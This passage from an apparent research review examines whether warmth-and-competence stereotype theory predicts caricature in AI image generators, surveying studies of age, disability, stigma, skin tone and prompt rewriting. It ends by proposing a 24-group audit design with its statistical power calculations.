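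The broad survey category is probably part of the problem. The "angry Black woman" stereotype is about a narrower group than "Black people", so a rating of the broad group can miss it, along with the difference between "Black professionals" and "poor Blacks". A fair test therefore needs survey ratings of exactly the group named in the prompt. Lawrence also reports a stereotype of the passive Asian woman, but the evidence for it is weaker. Generated Asian women seemed less dominant than real ones, but so did generated White women, and the two generated groups didn't differ. There were only three faces for each combination of race, sex, expression and source, so one unusual face could change a result no matter how many students saw it.

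Requests for humour produced a pattern that fits the distance prediction better. *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni, published in *Scientific Reports*. Research assistants generated images from 150 prompts about human activities, then told ChatGPT to make each image "funnier". Repeating the process brought the total to 600 images. Older people, heavy people and people with impaired vision became more common in the funnier versions, while racial and gender minorities became less common. For example, a neutral picture of someone reading might become a picture of an old person with thick glasses.

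Saumure and colleagues had expected the opposite for race and gender. They suggest that developers correct more for groups whose portrayal is politically sensitive. However, distance from the middle of the warmth and competence ratings would also explain much of the pattern, because the 2002 surveys placed older and disabled people far from the middle and Black and Hispanic people close to it. Visible markers would explain much of the pattern too, since bigger glasses or a bigger stomach are easy to draw. All three explanations predict the same pattern for these groups.

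Comparing rich people with Asians would be more informative. Both groups' warmth and competence ratings are far from the middle in the American surveys, but developers are much more likely to have corrected how a model portrays Asians. If distance from the middle matters most, the model should caricature both groups. If developers' corrections matter most, it should caricature mainly the rich.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary prompts. Asking for a funnier picture is close to asking for a caricature, and women made up only 9.8% of the people in the original images, so their share could not fall much.

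### Warmer and less able

The closest evidence on mixed stereotypes from image generators concerns older people. *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* (Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,056 portraits generated with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. The prompts named an older person, a person with dementia or just a person, and some specified a man or a woman. Four coders examined the images without knowing which prompt or model produced them.

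| DALL·E 3 portraits | Older people | People with dementia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive expression | 36.9% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Negative expression | 4.7% | 34.2% | 3.1% |
| Images of someone sitting | 88 | 59 | 8 |

Older people smiled about three times as often as the comparison group, which fits a stereotype of warmth. They were also shown sitting more often, which could fit a stereotype of low competence, but this is much weaker evidence. The coders recorded each person as either sitting or having an unclear posture, never as standing, so many comparison portraits may have left the chair out of the frame. DALL·E 3 also showed more of the body for older people, with 27 partial-body images against 2, which could make sitting easier to see. The published posture counts add up to 538 for 528 images, but an error of that size couldn't explain a gap of 80.

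People can also sit for portraits without looking incapable. No viewers rated the people in the portraits for warmth or competence, and there were no survey ratings to compare them with. The study can therefore show that portraits of older people lean towards the stereotype, but not that they exaggerate it.

The dementia portraits don't fit as neatly. People probably see someone with dementia as less able than an older person in general, so a mixed stereotype should still include warmth. DALL·E 3 instead gave more of these people negative expressions than positive ones. Midjourney hardly followed the pattern. It showed no older people sitting, and so few people smiled that Osinga and colleagues had to combine positive and neutral expressions. An older model, DALL·E 2, also gave no clear support. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports no significant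 difference in how often positive, neutral and negative expressions appeared in DALL·E 2's pictures of older adults from 2022 and 2023.

Disability provides somewhat better support, because Lichtenberg and colleagues scored both dimensions with CLIP and found that disabled people were rated as warm but not competent. Images of psychiatric care may contain a similar stereotype. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* reports that a request for a realistic picture of electroconvulsive therapy produced a cartoon-style woman surrounded by butterflies and flowers, while a picture of resuscitation was more accurate. The researchers connect this to the belief that people with severe mental illness are childlike and can't look after themselves. However, this is only one image, and the flowers may have more to do with the treatment's name than with the patient.

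The mixed pattern occurs, particularly in images of disability and in DALL·E 3's images of older people, but it varies too much between models for survey ratings alone to predict it.

### Low on both, but not most alike

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) tested sameness across a much wider range of groups. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 50 images of each of 93 stigmatised identities, including psoriasis, old age, homelessness and gang membership. For comparison, they generated images of "a person" with no stigma.

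The researchers measured variety in skin tone with ΔE, a number for how different two colours look to people. It is 0 for identical colours, and below 5 most viewers can hardly tell two skin tones apart. For each prompt, they averaged the difference between each image's skin tone and the prompt's mean, so a lower value means the people shown have more similar skin tones.

In the newest version, SDXL, 64.82% of the images of stigmatised people had a colour difference below the comparison value. But the average difference was only slightly smaller for the stigmatised groups (4.56) than for "a person" (4.79). The averages for types of stigma are more useful for testing the theory.

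| Prompts | ΔE, version 1.5 | ΔE, version 2.1 | ΔE, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person" | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| Drug use (5 identities) | 8.13 | 10.52 | 6.38 |
| Working class or poor (1) | 8.58 | 5.21 | 6.57 |
| Disability (11) | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| Disease (20) | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 |

Poor people were rated low on both dimensions in the 2002 surveys, and drug users presumably belong near them. If low warmth and competence predicted caricature, SDXL's images of each group should have looked the most alike, but they varied more than its images of "a person". Images of disabled people, who have a mixed stereotype, varied less. Images of drug users were more varied in all three versions, but the result for poor people changed direction between versions and comes from a single prompt, so it deserves less weight. Homeless people, gang members and sex offenders were grouped in a mixed category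 with divorced and childless people, so the published averages can't show how alike the images of them looked.

This counts against the prediction, but only for skin tone, because a model could give fifty drug users different complexions and the same hollow cheeks. A better test would measure how similar a group's members are in posture, clothing and setting and, in video, in their actions.

The poor people SDXL generated varied in skin tone but were much darker on average than its default person. Their average skin lightness was 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 58 for the default person and 61 for poor people in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fraser and colleagues had already seen darker skin in images for "poor" in 2022. The link between poverty and dark skin is a stereotype, but ratings of warmth or competence might not reflect it at all.

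*AI-Generated Images of Substance Use and Recovery* describes ChatGPT's default images of people who use drugs as reflecting and amplifying harmful biases, which fits the prediction that this group would be portrayed negatively. The researchers then set up a version of ChatGPT that followed guidelines for respectful images. This changed who appeared but did not produce variety. Black people were now the central figure in 83% of the pictures and White people in 12%, and 74% showed Black women in what the researchers call stereotyped recovery scenes.

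### Snow, chalets and hidden rewriting

The clearest case of sameness has no obvious connection to warmth or competence. Many commercial image services use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, often without the user knowing. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. Each original prompt combined one of 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with one of 31 pairings of place and language, such as Italy in Italian.

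For Finland, the services kept adding words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the prompt was about advertising, politics or family life. Switzerland received the Alps, chalets, chocolate and fondue. The researchers scored this flattening with two numbers:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The score is the average of the two, so if 18% of the words added for a place are distinctive and at least one of the top ten appears in 90% of its prompts, the score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54. Finland and Switzerland scored highest, with values up to 0.55, while the United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

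The ranking depends partly on the formula. Urman and colleagues say they chose the ordinary average to penalise places with one high and one low number, but it favours them. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would give the place in the example only 0.40, so a place with 0.35 and 0.60 would overtake it with 0.46. The finding about snow holds under any formula, because the ten words reached 77% to 96% of the prompts in the Swiss and Nordic cases.

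To test whether rewriting also changed the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. With the rewritten prompts, flattening in descriptions of the images rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Kangaroos became typical of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the image models added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts. A smaller test with Switzerland showed that rewriting had an effect beyond that of the prompt's language.

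The study compares places. Many of its scenes involve people, such as families or workers, but nobody rated how warm or competent the Finns or the Swiss seemed. Still, it is hard to see how either dimension would explain why Switzerland was among the most flattened places and Germany among the least, since stereotypes of the two populations are presumably similar. One possible explanation is that the Swiss Alps are an obvious image to add to any scene, while Germany may have no single equivalent.

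Caricature can come from the generator as well as from prompt rewriting. In the humour experiment, the researchers traced the changes mainly to the image generator, not to ChatGPT's descriptions. An auditor who finds that a video service caricatures a group should therefore save the rewritten prompts, if the service returns them, before attributing the caricature to the video model.

### Other explanations

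Four rival predictors could explain at least part of the evidence.

| Predictor | Supporting case | Difficulty | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible markers | chalets, wheelchairs, thick glasses | markers can't explain stories about hardship | how many people name the same object or feature for the group |
| Scarce training data | less varied skin tones for disabled and ill people | drug users varied more | how many captions in a public dataset name the group |
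| Developers' corrections | fewer racial minorities in "funnier" images | companies rarely disclose them | raters' estimates of how much criticism a bad portrayal would bring |
| Further dimensions | struggle in stories, frailty in older people | there are many to choose from | survey ratings for health, status, beliefs and so on |

Visible markers have the most varied support as a predictor of caricature. The mechanism is also plausible, because an image model has to make the group recognisable. If the prompt says "a blind person", a white cane does this, and the model may include one every time. An unemployed person has no comparable marker. Markers probably predict how similar a group's clips are better than they predict low warmth or competence ratings, since a cane makes clips alike without making anyone look cold or incapable.

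Wilson and colleagues suggest that a model's outputs for a group may look alike because it learned from few pictures of that group and relies heavily on them. They didn't test this by counting training images. The flattening scores don't fit this explanation well either, because Romania was among the least flattened places, and the training data seems unlikely to have contained far more pictures of Romania than of Switzerland.

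Corrections are harder to study because a developer might diversify who appears, soften the portrayal or block the prompt. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* reports that DALL·E 3 refused to generate "a person with a severe (mental) illness". A group with no clips can't be included in a test of the theory. If services refuse mainly the most stigmatised groups, the remaining groups will have more similar survey ratings, and any correlation between those ratings and caricature will look weaker than it is.

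The taxonomy by Nicolas and Caliskan supports adding further dimensions. Its 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the characteristics that the three language models listed, while warmth and competence alone covered only about 54% for ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3. In ChatGPT's lists, beliefs accounted for 10% of the content, status for 9%, appearance for 7%, emotions for 5% and health for 4%. Appearance probably matters more in video than these figures suggest, because a clip of a person has to show what they look like.

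Dimensions that cover more content don't necessarily predict caricature better. Nicolas and Caliskan also tested how well the dimensions predicted each model's overall opinion of a group. Adding them to a single score for pleasantness raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 53% for ChatGPT, from 28% to 43% for Mixtral and from 29% to 34% for Llama 3. The added dimensions included those that make up warmth and competence, so the gain doesn't show what health or beliefs contribute beyond those two.

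Survey distance may also need to be weighted by how much of each stereotype concerns warmth and how much concerns competence. In their study of direction and representativeness, Nicolas and Caliskan found that ChatGPT described both welfare recipients and unemployed people as fairly cold, with no significant difference in how cold, but words about warmth or coldness were far more prominent for welfare recipients (d = 3.55). A video model might then make welfare recipients look unfriendly and unemployed people look merely idle, even though the surveys would give the two groups similar warmth scores.

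### A test with 24 groups

A direct test would need many groups and would have to measure the rival explanations for each. One design would use 24 groups, six from each combination of high and low warmth and competence, with 30 clips per group. Every group would appear in the same ordinary activities, such as making breakfast or repairing a bicycle, so that differences in how competent the groups appear couldn't come from the task.

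If every group far from the middle of the warmth and competence scales also had a strong visible marker, no analysis could separate the two explanations. Each combination of warmth and competence should therefore include groups with and without such a marker. The pairs below are guesses that a new survey would have to confirm.

| Stereotype | Strong marker | Weak marker |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | nurses | middle-class people |
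| Warm, not competent | blind people | people with an intellectual disability |
| Competent, not warm | rich people | accountants |
| Neither | homeless people | unemployed people |

One group of raters should answer the survey and another should judge the clips. If the same raters did both, their survey answers could influence how they saw the clips and inflate the agreement between the two sets of ratings.

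With h for the survey and m for the clips, as in the slope b, and subscripts w and c for warmth and competence, the distance and the exaggeration for each group are:

distance = √(h_w² + h_c²)

exaggeration = (h_w·m_w + h_c·m_c) / distance − distance

For the older people in the earlier example, the distance is √(0.7² + 0.8²) = 1.06. The clips go 1.59 points in the same direction, so the exaggeration is 0.53. A negative result would mean the clips weaken the stereotype or reverse it.

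Survey error can create a spurious negative correlation between distance and exaggeration when both are calculated from the same responses. If the survey happens to overstate a group's distance, it also makes the group's exaggeration too small. The auditor can avoid this by randomly splitting the survey respondents in half. One half supplies the distance used as the predictor, and the other supplies the h values used to calculate the exaggeration.

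The rivals then go into the same regression:

exaggeration = a + β₁·distance + β₂·marker + β₃·scarcity + β₄·correction + β₅·further dimensions

If β₁ stays clearly positive, distance predicts caricature beyond what the other predictors explain. If it falls to near zero once the marker score is included, warmth and competence were mostly proxies for visibility. A second regression, with the variety among each group's clips as the outcome, would test which groups are depicted most uniformly.

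The design produces 720 clips, but the sample size for these questions is 24, the number of groups. Distance is a property of the group, so all 30 clips of nurses share one value. More clips per group make each group's average more precise but don't add any groups. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the group's average is 0.15 with 30 clips and 0.05 with 300.

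For a simple correlation r across n groups, the usual test is:

t = r·√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 24 groups, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level (t above 2.07). An auditor who mistakenly used 720 as the sample size would count any correlation above 0.07 as significant. Adding the four rival predictors to the regression raises the threshold for distance to a partial correlation of 0.44, and five predictors are already a lot for 24 groups.

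If the true correlation were exactly at the 0.40 threshold, the test would miss it about half the time. The correlation would need to be about 0.55 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A non-significant result would therefore rule out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

Groups with mixed stereotypes and groups low on both warmth and competence need separate tests. Twelve of the groups would have mixed stereotypes. If each dimension had an independent 50% chance of being exaggerated, about three of the twelve would show exaggeration on both, and seven or more would be unlikely by chance. For groups low on both, the auditor would compare six groups with the other 18. The average difference in variety or negativity would need to be about one standard deviation across groups to be statistically significant.

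An auditor limited to 720 clips could detect weaker correlations by using 48 groups with 15 clips each instead of 24 groups with 30. The threshold for a significant simple correlation would drop from 0.40 to 0.28, and each group's average would be only modestly less precise. The measure of sameness would suffer more, since a variance estimated from 15 clips has a typical error of about 38%, compared with 26% from 30. Using 24 groups makes sense if sameness is the main question, and using 48 makes sense if exaggeration is.
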